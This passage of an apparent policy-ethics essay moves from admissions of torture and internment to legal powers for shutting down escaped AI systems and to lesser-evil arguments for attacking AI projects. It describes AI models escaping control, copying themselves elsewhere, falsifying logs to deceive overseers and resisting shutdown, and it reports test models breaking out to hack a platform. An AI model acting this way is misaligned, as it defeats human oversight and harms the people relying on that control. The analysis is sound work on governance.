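The subjects in the cheating experiments decided alone, for a few dollars, in sessions of an hour or less. A head of government decides with lawyers and intelligence officers present and usually does not profit directly. He can tell himself that he is acting for others, and somebody else carries out the order. He has also won elections, so he may differ greatly from the average student in ambition and experience of being watched.

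A more basic limit is that nearly all these experiments measure what a person does after his own good or bad act, whereas deterring the next leader requires one person's admission to change another's conduct. None of the licensing or donation experiments tests that, and none attaches a penalty like prosecution or loss of office. They can suggest that credit for remorse is dangerous and that planned atonement may be too, but they don't show how large either danger is in government.

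### American torture after the admission

After September 11, 2001, the CIA held prisoners in secret jails abroad and subjected some of them to long periods without sleep and to waterboarding, which creates a feeling of drowning. Two days after taking office in January 2009, President Barack Obama ordered the CIA to close the jails and restricted interrogators to the methods in the army's manual. Three months later he promised not to prosecute officers who had relied in good faith on the Justice Department's advice that the methods were legal. A prosecutor, John Durham, reviewed the treatment of 101 prisoners. The Justice Department closed the last two cases, both involving deaths in custody, in August 2012 without charging anyone.

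Obama admitted in August 2014 that "we tortured some folks", and added that the country should not feel too "sanctimonious" about people who had worked under great pressure. In December the Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its investigation, which found that the CIA had held at least 119 men, at least 26 of them wrongly, and that its harsh interrogation methods had not been effective. A Pew survey taken within days found that 51 per cent of Americans thought the methods had been justified and 29 per cent thought they had not.

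Fourteen months after the report, Donald Trump campaigned on a promise to bring back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse". Even after the admission, then, a candidate could advocate torture and win. Once in office, Trump said he believed torture worked but would defer to his defence secretary, James Mattis, who opposed it. His staff drafted an order that could have led to reopening the secret jails, but he never signed it, and there is no public evidence that the CIA has revived the programme.

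Trump also faced a legal obstacle. In 2015 the Senate had voted 78 to 21 to write the limits in Obama's order into law, so no president could lift them alone. The Senate's report probably helped to win that vote. If so, a detailed admission did restrain a later leader, through a law. But the CIA had last used waterboarding in 2003, and Congress and the Supreme Court had both restricted the treatment of prisoners before Obama took office. The programme had been shrinking for years and might have stayed closed without any admission.

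The careers of those involved are easier to interpret. Gina Haspel had run a secret prison in Thailand in 2002 where interrogators waterboarded a prisoner, and she later drafted the cable that ordered the destruction of videotapes of such sessions. When Trump nominated her to direct the CIA in 2018, she first declined to call the interrogation programme immoral. She then wrote to Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, that the CIA should not have undertaken it. Warner said he would vote for her, and the Senate confirmed her by 54 votes to 45. Her letter may have been sincere, and it put her on record against repeating the programme. But an ambitious officer could learn from it that a late admission removes an obstacle to promotion.

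### British denial

British ministers spent most of the same period insisting that their country did not take part in torture. Ruth Blakeley and Sam Raphael, who have reconstructed the movements of the CIA's prisoners, argue in *British torture in the 'war on terror'* (2017) that this denial was untenable. On their account, British officials rarely abused prisoners themselves but supplied questions and intelligence to the people who did, and a set of policies let the officials claim that they were respecting the law.

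Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee confirmed much of this in June 2018. It counted 232 cases in which British officers kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected that those services were mistreating prisoners. The government admitted little apart from its May 2018 apology to Belhaj and Boudchar. In 2019 it refused a judge-led inquiry and issued new guidance with a presumption against proceeding where there was a real risk of torture. A defence ministry policy that Raphael had obtained that year let ministers approve sharing intelligence despite such a risk if they thought the benefits justified it. In a 2020 article, Blakeley and Raphael wrote of the "future-proofing" of British torture.

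The government that admitted more also ended up with the stricter rule, which fits the claim that admitting guilt restrains later leaders. But the two cases differed from the start. Americans had run the jails, so their government had a programme to close and methods to ban. A simple rule against benefiting from somebody else's torture is harder to write. Neither government convicted any senior official.

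An older British case shows that a leader's promise can be forgotten when nobody is punished for the original wrong. In 1971 soldiers and police in Northern Ireland hooded suspects, deprived them of sleep and food, subjected them to loud noise and made them stand for hours against a wall. Edward Heath, the prime minister, told Parliament in March 1972 that interrogators would not use these techniques again. Nobody was punished. In September 2003 British soldiers in Basra hooded Baha Mousa, an Iraqi hotel worker, forced him into stress positions and beat him to death. The public inquiry into his death found that the defence ministry had largely lost track of Heath's ban. Many of the soldiers had never been told about it, so whether it had included a confession of guilt could hardly have mattered.

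### Internment in American courts since 1988

The United States apologized for the wartime camps, paid compensation and published an investigation. Seventeen years before the apology, Congress had banned detaining citizens without its authorization. If admitting guilt ever restrains later governments, it should do so in this case.

Some evidence suggests that the apology did restrain a later president. Norman Mineta, whom the government had sent to a camp as a boy, was secretary of transportation on September 11, 2001. He recalled President George W. Bush telling a meeting soon afterwards that he did not want what happened to Mineta in 1942 to happen again. Mineta also forbade airlines to single out passengers by ethnicity. The government did detain hundreds of immigrants, mostly from Muslim countries, but it did not round up whole communities. But the attackers were foreigners whom the FBI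 identified within days, and the country did not face an invasion, so we cannot know whether Bush would have acted differently without the apology.

The statute's effect is easier to trace, though limited. In 2002 the military began holding José Padilla, an American citizen arrested in Chicago, as an enemy combatant without charge. A federal appeals court ruled the next year that the 1971 law forbade this. The Supreme Court then held that Padilla had sued in the wrong district, and a different appeals court ruled for the government. Officials moved him to the ordinary criminal courts in 2006, more than three years after his military detention began.

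The old argument also persisted. Justice Antonin Scalia told law students in 2014 that *Korematsu* was wrong, but added that "you are kidding yourself if you think the same thing will not happen again". In November 2016 a prominent Trump supporter cited the wartime camps on television as a precedent for a register of Muslim immigrants.

The clearest return of internment-era law came in March 2025, when Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The act lets a president detain and remove citizens of a hostile nation during a declared war or an invasion, and Roosevelt used it after Pearl Harbor to detain Japanese, German and Italian non-citizens. Trump applied it to alleged members of a Venezuelan gang, and within hours his government had flown more than 130 of them to a prison in El Salvador without giving them a chance to contest the accusation. Human Rights Watch later reported that guards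 there had tortured Venezuelans the United States had sent.

In April the Supreme Court voted five to four to lift a judge's order that had stopped further removals. It relied partly on a 1948 decision that let the government expel a German under the same Act, but it also held that detainees must have notice and a chance to go to court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that when the Court had gone wrong before, as in *Korematsu*, it had at least left a record of how. In September 2025 an appeals panel ruled two to one that the gang's activities were not an invasion, but the full court set that ruling aside and reheard the case in January 2026.

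Government lawyers could hardly have relied on *Korematsu* after the Supreme Court disowned it in 2018, but they could still use the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. Congress had apologised for the treatment of citizens and permanent residents of Japanese ancestry under Roosevelt's order, but it had not repealed the Act. Members of Congress proposed repealing it before Trump used it, and the proposal failed. The admission therefore discredited one legal basis for detaining people by nationality without removing another.

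### Admission with and without a cost

These cases cannot isolate the effect of an admission. A government usually admits a wrong after public opinion has turned against it, and that change in opinion would make the government less likely to repeat the wrong even without an admission. Each new emergency also differs from the last, and torture that officials have hidden would look like restraint in the record.

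Comparisons across many countries reduce some of these problems. Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink (2010) studied about a hundred countries that had moved towards democracy or out of civil war, and found less repression where courts had prosecuted officials for human rights abuses. Tricia Olsen, Leigh Payne and Andrew Reiter (2010) found that truth commissions, which investigate and publish abuses without punishing anyone, were associated with worse human rights when countries used them alone. Countries that combined trials with amnesties did better. Both comparisons mostly concern ordinary repression, not justified wrongs, and governments strong enough to try their former rulers may also be better at controlling the police. Still, the comparisons give some support to the view that admitting guilt restrains later leaders when someone is also punished for the wrong.

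The American and British cases are consistent with that view but do not test it. Taxpayers paid the compensation for the camps long after Roosevelt had died, and nobody was convicted for the CIA's programme or for Britain's part in it. None of these governments combined a prompt admission with a penalty for the person who gave the order, so we do not know how a successor would have responded. The evidence does not support the claim that admission alone restrains later leaders. There is better evidence that specific statutes do, such as the 2015 limits on interrogation, which still bound a president who said he believed in torture.

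## Government powers to shut down dangerous AI systems

The limits on interrogation held because Congress had put them into law before a president wanted to go beyond them. Neither Congress nor California has yet given officials a similar written rule for shutting down an AI system that escapes its makers' control, though both had proposals pending at the start of December 2026.

An invented case helps show what difference a law would make. A large AI company owns a data centre, where it runs its newest model and rents spare machines to other businesses. One tenant, a hospital, keeps its patient records there but does not use the model. At two in the morning, a bank's security team warns the government that an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, is breaking into the bank's accounts from the data centre. The team thinks the model has escaped and copied itself onto machines that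 nobody has identified. The company checks its logs and finds nothing unusual. An official in Washington orders the whole data centre shut down.

The hospital loses its records for eleven hours and turns ambulances away. A woman who has had a stroke reaches another hospital forty minutes late and never speaks again.

### What officials can do now

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) ask whether American authorities could stop an escaped AI system by cutting off its electricity. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could legally do this quickly.

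They rank it last of six responses because it is the costliest and least precise. The other five can also fail. The system may hide its escape from the company. The company can disconnect the system and cancel its passwords, but the system may have other passwords that nobody knows about. The company can shut down the model, but not copies on machines it does not control. Whoever runs the building that houses those machines may refuse to close it, and a court order takes time. Officials could try to cut the building off from the internet, but they would have to reach every private firm that provides a connection, and their legal powers over those firms are ill-suited, untested or both.

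Even cutting a data centre's grid connection may not shut it down. In two recent incidents, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost grid power. If the company will not act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts.

They study only systems that cannot quickly move elsewhere, and concede that cutting the power is unlikely to stop a system that can. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so many small and inconspicuous sites could host a copy.

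The paper sets aside threats to civilisation, because officials might then quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Gross made the same prediction about torture. If it is right, officials will act outside the law in the gravest cases, and the legal gap matters most for moderate dangers like the one in the data centre. In that case, the official can spend hours looking for a judge, close the building without authority, or use an existing law that roughly fits. The longer it takes to go through a judge, the more attractive the other two options become to an official who believes the bank.

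In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. This seems to be the only order of its kind so far.

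Export law controls which technology leaves the country, so it is an odd basis for acting against a system that is dangerous at home. Gross feared stretching the law in this way more than breaking it openly, because later officials can cite the resulting order as precedent, perhaps to block a model for a worse reason.

Governors may also be able to stretch existing laws. The Cato Institute points out that many state emergency laws were written for floods and fires but cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Colgan and colleagues worry that officials can do too little, while Cato worries that they can do too much. Both could be right, because a vague law would let a governor sign an order within minutes but would also give the data centre's lawyers plenty of grounds to contest it.

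### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from providing access to such a system. Each company would have to be able to stop running the system, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely.

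The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident would qualify if the system did any of the following outside structured testing:

- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- hid its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
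- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

This trigger is strict in that the incident must already have happened, so the bill shares the weakness of Ackerman's requirement that an attack come first. The Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models because of what they could do, not because of an incident. The bill's emergency power would therefore not clearly have covered that order, although the sponsors say the bill addresses the problem.

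In another way the trigger is very loose, because a loss of control does not have to harm anyone. A system that booked a meeting room for some purpose of its own would arguably meet the definition. Only the requirement that orders be proportionate would then protect the company from a drastic one.

The exception for testing could also lead to disputes. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The sponsors cite this incident as a reason for the bill, but OpenAI could argue that the exception covers it because it happened during a test. The government would presumably reply that a test ends once the system leaves its controlled environment.

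A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company would also have sixty days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and provides no compensation.

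The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Three other members of the House outlined a separate SAFE AI Act on 19 November, which would create emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that this standard depends on judgement rather than measurement, so whoever holds the power would have to interpret it under pressure.

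### California's recommendations

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom told a state agency to study a "kill switch" for the most powerful AI models, with independent specialists regularly checking that it worked (*Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). His office announced the agency's recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these recommendations, the state would set safety standards that companies now largely set for themselves, and independent testers would check models throughout training and use. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

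California's proposed conditions for a shutdown order are tighter than the federal bill's in some respects. According to an Anadolu Agency report carried in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves.

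The federal bill would let officials act only after an incident, though the incident need not have harmed anyone, whereas California's plan would let them act on a threat alone. California's plan would therefore be more useful against a sudden catastrophe but more vulnerable to false alarms. Neither proposal is binding yet. Legislators return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on the recommendations starting in January.

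### Whether the switch would work

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason for its article *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He expects companies to meet only the official standard, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. He also notes that American law does not govern Chinese systems. In his view, a government kill switch for any information technology is "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it. An earlier proposal for an emergency switch over the internet failed in 2010, partly because of fears for free speech.

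Thierer's doubts about effectiveness fit the Brown paper's criticism that current proposals settle who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to stop it. California at least addresses this problem. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, companies would have to plan shutdowns with their cloud providers, and independent technical bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. But the state's report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

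This complaint also affects whether the order is justified, because an order that harms innocent people needs a reasonable chance of preventing something worse. In the earlier notation, *q* is the chance that the act prevents the catastrophe. If the bank is right about the escape but the model has already copied itself to another country, *q* is close to zero. The shutdown then takes away the woman's speech for almost no benefit, even though the alarm was true.

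Thierer's worry about abuse is a separate matter, and it becomes more serious if the shutdown switch works well. A public frightened of AI may forgive a great deal of abuse. The Cato Institute thinks that this fear may make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency has happened. It cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent thought it significantly or moderately likely.

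Cato accepts that a governor may need emergency powers against AI in rare cases. It wants the legislature to vote on any declaration within about fourteen days, and it wants the declaration to rest on objective findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's own unexamined warning would not be enough. The declaration should also expire after a fixed term, with each renewal requiring a new vote and new evidence, and it should not give officials the most sweeping powers, such as taking over private property. These limits would still let a governor act in the first few hours, and the order in the data centre did all its harm within eleven hours.

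### The data centre with a statute

Suppose first that Congress has passed the AI Kill Switch Act and the official is the Secretary of Homeland Security. She has to determine that an incident has occurred, but the bill does not specify how strong her evidence must be.

The company's clean logs should reassure her less if an escaped system can falsify them. In an example that Colgan and colleagues describe, an escaped agent feeds false logs to the firm that runs it. On the earlier figures for false alarms, one adviser's warning is right about 8 per cent of the time. Suppose logs look clean in 95 per cent of false alarms. If they look clean in only 10 per cent of real escapes, clean logs cut the chance of an escape from 8 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if escaped systems falsify their logs well enough to look clean in 80 per cent of real escapes, the chance falls only to about 7 per cent.

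The logs may be almost useless to the Secretary as evidence. It would be worse to treat them as a sign of escape, as General DeWitt in 1942 treated the absence of sabotage as a sign that sabotage was coming. She needs evidence that the model cannot alter, such as traffic records from the building's internet providers. If that evidence were independent of the bank's warning and just as reliable, it would raise the chance of an escape to 45 per cent. It might also show that a human thief was using the model through an ordinary account, which the company could close without affecting the hospital's machines.

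The wrong to the woman differs from the wrong to Walzer's prisoner. The leader ordered the prisoner's pain as a means of finding the bombs, whereas the Secretary's plan would have worked just as well if the ambulance had arrived in time. The Secretary's order is much easier to justify because it does not break a rule against deliberately harming the innocent, so it does not require a danger on the scale of a supreme emergency. If the alarm is false and nobody built the system to do harm, de Wijze would probably not speak of dirty hands.

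The woman still has a complaint. She is much like the one person on the trolley's other track, whose death is not part of the bystander's plan either, and Eggert holds that turning the trolley infringes that person's right. Congress cannot waive the woman's right by statute. If the Secretary never asked who else used the building, the woman also has a simpler complaint, because an hour's warning might have let the hospital move its records. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when she writes her general rules, but the bill does not repeat this requirement for emergency orders.

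The woman may never learn why her ambulance turned round. The company must notify the model's operators and users as far as practicable, but the hospital was neither, since it only rented machines. The Secretary must tell Congress what she determined, what she ordered and which company received the order, but not who was hurt. The bill also exempts from freedom-of-information laws any nonpublic information that the company submits. California's investigation after every order would be more likely to identify the woman, if the investigators looked beyond the AI company.

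Congress approved the power when it passed the act, so nobody has to approve this use of it. Cato's fourteen-day vote would come thirteen days after the hospital had its records back. A legislature can still hold a hearing, but the members who voted for the power may be reluctant to hear from the woman.

Only the company faces a penalty, and only if it disobeys. Because the penalty is $20 million a day, the company will probably comply first and argue later, when the order is already over. The bill gives the hospital and the woman no petition of their own. She could sue the company, but it will answer that it obeyed the government. If she sues the government instead, a long-standing exception in federal law protects decisions that involve an official's discretion, as choosing how to respond to an escaped AI system surely does.

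The bill also provides no compensation for the harm. A court might hold that the constitution does not require any either, if it compared the shutdown to pulling down a house to stop a fire, as Chief Justice Vinson did with the destruction of the Manila oil depots. Nielsen would see this as a sad accident, not a wrong, provided that the order was the lesser evil. On Eggert's view, the Secretary has infringed a right and nobody has admitted it. The order is legal, but the law leaves nobody responsible for answering the woman.

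### The same night without a statute

Without the act, the Secretary calls the company, which points to its clean logs and refuses to close the building. She sends federal agents to shut it down, including its generators, although her lawyers have told her they can find no authority for it.

An official who could lose her post or face a lawsuit has more reason to be careful about the evidence. She might ask for the traffic records before sending anyone to shut a system down. But fear of a lawsuit may also make her wait until morning while a dangerous system spreads, and the people it harms would have grounds for complaint too.

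Her order now wrongs more people. The woman's injury is the same, but the company and every tenant have also lost the use of their property to someone with no legal power to take it. A court could rule that she lacked that power, which would give the hospital a clearer finding than it could get under the statute.

The raid would be harder to hide than torture in a secret jail, since dozens of businesses would notice it. The Secretary could more easily hide her reasons by classifying the bank's warning and asking the public to trust her. Evidence could also disappear by accident. The bill requires a company under an emergency order to preserve the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its activity records. Without the statute, nobody has this duty, and a sudden loss of power could destroy whatever was in the machines' memory. Perhaps nobody could then establish whether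 the model had escaped, or whether the Secretary had committed a justified wrong or made a mistake.

Congress could indemnify her, but it would probably judge by results, and if investigators found the model on the hospital's machines, few people would ask about the ambulance. The investigators' findings should not affect the woman's claim, but they would probably affect her chance of getting a hearing.

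The legal risk that Gross relies on is smaller than it looks. No American official has closed a data centre to stop an escaped AI system, so the Secretary could claim qualified immunity by arguing that no right was clearly established. The judges might then never decide whether the raid was legal. The woman would have to depend on a private bill or a settlement, and the government might settle without admitting anything.

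The Secretary could also telephone the company's chief executive and say that she would be grateful if he shut the building down. Officials will often prefer this because a voluntary shutdown is faster than any court order. If he agreed, there would be no order for Congress to ratify and little for a court to review. The company could tell its tenants that there had been an outage, and the hospital's contract would probably limit what the hospital could recover. The Secretary could tell herself that she had only asked. The woman, however, would have even less of a claim than after an unlawful raid.

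A statute could close this route by treating an official's request as an order once the company complied. It could also borrow from Canada's Emergencies Act and compensate anyone harmed by a shutdown, without requiring proof that the official was at fault. A surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors could fund this compensation instead of general taxation. According to CalMatters, California's advisers already want such a surcharge to fund a public computing service.

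Even with compensation, the woman would not know what had happened to her. The inquiry would have to trace everyone who depended on the building, and the Secretary, or someone who could speak for her department, would have to write to the woman and admit that the government had closed the building for other people's safety and had harmed her by doing so. If part of the compensation came out of the department's own budget, as Ackerman proposed for detainees, the next Secretary would also have a reason to find out who else was in a building before closing it.

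## Lesser-evil arguments for attacking AI projects or for building them

The Secretary may be able to close an American data centre, but she has no authority over one in another country. People who think that an advanced AI system could kill everyone, wherever it runs, have therefore proposed measures more drastic than a shutdown order. Some want governments to attack or sabotage foreign AI projects if necessary. Others would let accidents happen as a warning, or would build the dangerous system themselves before someone more careless does. All of them appeal to a lesser evil, and they usually say more about the evil they would prevent than about what they would owe the people they harm.

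### Enforcing a treaty by airstrike

The best-known proposal for attacking AI projects is Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

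Three years later, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he wrote that diplomats should first warn the offending country plainly, and that if it refused to comply, it should be attacked with conventional weapons only. He distinguishes lawful force, which people can predict and avoid, from violence that could come from anyone. Just as a taxpayer knows that he will stay out of jail if he pays, a government would know that nobody will bomb it if it builds no secret data centre.

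The strike would break the rule against attacking a country that has not attacked anyone, and would probably kill people working in the building. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, defends the proposal by arguing that there would be no violence unless rogue actors broke the treaty, and that they would then "bring the consequences on themselves". That may be true of the government that ordered the construction, but a technician working there has neither waived nor forfeited his right to life. His death would at least not be part of the plan, so he is more like the woman whose ambulance turned round than like Walzer's prisoner. The risk of nuclear war is harder to defend, because it falls on millions of people who had nothing to do with the data centre.

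Yudkowsky is unusually frank about the harm that enforcement could do. After his TIME article, he wrote that enforcing a treaty can mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people, and that threatening such things is not very different morally from doing them. But he does not discuss what the attackers would owe the family of a technician they killed.

He also cites a precedent, Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* replied that the raid was unlawful, though the commenter thought Israel had been right to carry it out. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the raid and declared Iraq entitled to redress, and Israel agreed to compensate the engineer's family. Yudkowsky could easily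 add this kind of repair to his proposal. It is less clear that the raid worked. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that it had pushed Iraq into a secret weapons programme, whereas Yudkowsky thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes an article on "Protective Actions" against countries that try to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Its notes allow narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed, and require the force to stop once the threat is gone. According to the notes, describing these actions openly should deter violations and make the power harder to misuse. These limits are much like Walzer's, but the attacking governments would presumably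 decide for themselves when diplomacy had failed.

Hardly anyone disputes that extinction is grave enough for a lesser-evil argument. Walzer, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, names the destruction of humanity as the one loss greater than the end of a community. People disagree about how likely extinction is. One reader of the TIME article put the risk of ruin at about 1 per cent and thought the proposed measures deranged at that level, but accepted that they would look very different at 50 per cent. Another replied that 1 per cent of eight billion people is 80 million, but was defending only decades of safety research, which would wrong far fewer people than an airstrike.

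The same multiplication gives alarming results for bombing. Suppose a strike has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, an average of one million deaths. Since extinction would kill eight billion, the calculation would favour the strike if the chance that it prevented extinction were higher than 1 in 8,000. A government could then justify bombing a data centre that was almost certainly harmless. Yudkowsky does not need this arithmetic, because he thinks disaster is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Governments that are less sure would need strong evidence that the particular data centre was dangerous.

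### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They compared the contest over AI to the Cold War nuclear standoff. Under what they called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, no great power would try to race ahead, because each would know that its rivals would sabotage any project that threatened their survival, by means ranging from covert interference to physical destruction.

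In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend deterrence by sabotage partly by predicting that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that states will threaten sabotage anyway, so the task is to make those threats stable. Dershowitz defended torture warrants in the same way. If the prediction is right, rules for sabotage may be better than none, but it does not follow that any particular act of sabotage is permissible.

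Sabotage would break the rules against interfering in another country and destroying other people's property. It would wrong the company, its workers, and customers who had nothing to do with the model, such as a hospital that rents machines in the same building. If the attack stayed covert, these people would not know whom to blame. Covert sabotage is the most convenient kind, but a government that denies an operation can neither apologise for it nor pay for the damage.

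The motive for the attack also matters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which suggests that such a regime may arise by default, lists two possible motives, fear that a rival will lose control of its AI and fear that the rival will gain a strategic advantage. A loss of control could be a catastrophe for everyone. Losing a strategic advantage is usually far less serious than the destruction of a people, so a state that sabotages a well-controlled project to keep its position is acting as a realist and can hardly claim a supreme emergency.

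Critics mostly doubt that the threats would work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether rivals could see the progress they are supposed to deter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence needs the main governments to share certain beliefs before a crisis, that there is always someone "who doesn't get the word", and that better hardware and algorithms would weaken deterrence over time. It also grants that an unrestrained race carries its own risk of escalation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that a state would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity, or that it could eliminate the rival's programme if it did.

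Sabotage of this kind is much less terrible than the nuclear threats it is modeled on, because its targets are machines, not cities. But Walzer complained that nuclear deterrence had made supreme emergency a permanent condition, and his complaint applies here too, because an exception that governments must always be ready to use is no longer much of an exception.

### Pivotal acts

A private company might also act on its own. Yudkowsky uses the term *pivotal act* for something a company with the first powerful AI system could do to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. In 2022 he gave destroying the world's AI chips as an example, but said it only stood in for whatever act would really be possible.

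Such an act would damage property in every country, without the consent of any government or electorate. It would wrong a great many people who depend on computers, including patients in hospitals. The company could hardly compensate them all, and nobody could force it to try, because it would have just become more powerful than any court.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to the idea in two essays that year. He argued that a company known to be planning a pivotal act would frighten other companies and governments, who would then race or move against it. Its own staff would also have reason to distrust each other, since whoever controlled the system would control the world. Above all, Critch thought people were confusing the need for some way to stop dangerous AI with the need for a single group to impose it. He suggested that companies could instead show governments what their systems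 can do, and governments could then set and enforce limits.

Critch's route depends on governments acting quickly and competently, and Yudkowsky had little faith in them at the time. In 2026, however, Yudkowsky reported that politicians had added export controls to a proposed American ban on new data centres after he pointed out that AI in another country would be just as dangerous. He called politicians "a lot more sensible" in some cases than he had once believed. The treaty he now wants is closer to what Critch proposed, because public bodies would produce the pivotal outcome.

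### Accidents as warnings

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that ordinary safety work could backfire. If engineers prevent small accidents, the public will stay complacent and never support a ban on the research that could lead to extinction. They suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents* (Philosophy of AI), doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be needed. They consider this close to terrorism, which also harms people to create useful fear.

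Whether the objection applies depends on what the planners do. They wrong no one if they campaign after an accident that nobody could have prevented, as newspapers often do. A researcher who chooses to work on something other than AI safety probably wrongs nobody either. But an engineer who knows about a dangerous fault and keeps quiet so that it will hurt someone breaks a duty to the people at risk. The plan also relies on their suffering, because an accident that harmed nobody would alarm fewer people. This makes the victims more like the prisoner in the colonial capital than the technician in the bombed data centre. Cappelen and his colleagues also mention near accidents, which would avoid this problem if they frightened people enough.

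Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that the plan would work. Companies would describe a small accident as a glitch they can fix, and a very large one might come too late for any response. The most dangerous systems might behave well until they are too powerful to stop, in which case there would be no warning.

They propose relying instead on anger about lost jobs. If AI replaces workers quickly enough, labour movements in many countries may demand a ban, which would also protect humanity from extinction. In the short run, this might mean supporting faster automation and opposing measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections and income transfers. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write.

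They admit that this is "ethically dubious" but consider it less so than exploiting accidents. They reason that people generally let firms replace workers with machines, with proper notice, because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. This defence does not fit their plan very well, since they want a ban before most of those benefits arrive and want the job losses because of the harm they cause.

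The plan also makes it harder to repair the harm it does. The obvious compensation for someone who has lost her job is an income transfer, which the planners would oppose until the ban had passed. They would also have to act in secret. Sterri and Skjelbred imagine one group hastening automation while another organises the backlash, and they concede that the scheme might defeat itself if the public found out. Walzer's leader has to be able to tell the people he has wronged what he did to them, but these planners could not do that without wrecking their plan.

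### People without office

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Whatever the motive, a person who fears human extinction from AI might claim to have dirty hands after such an attack. The claim fails, but not simply because the person holds no office, since Stocker and Eggert both hold that people can have dirty hands in private life.

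Walzer's leader is torn because he has a duty to protect the public. Walzer wrote that no government may put the life of its community at risk while it can act to reduce the danger, and that this is "what political leaders are for". Nobody has given a private attacker this duty, so he neglects no official duty by leaving Altman alone. He also has no post to be removed from, and nobody can require him to explain himself beforehand.

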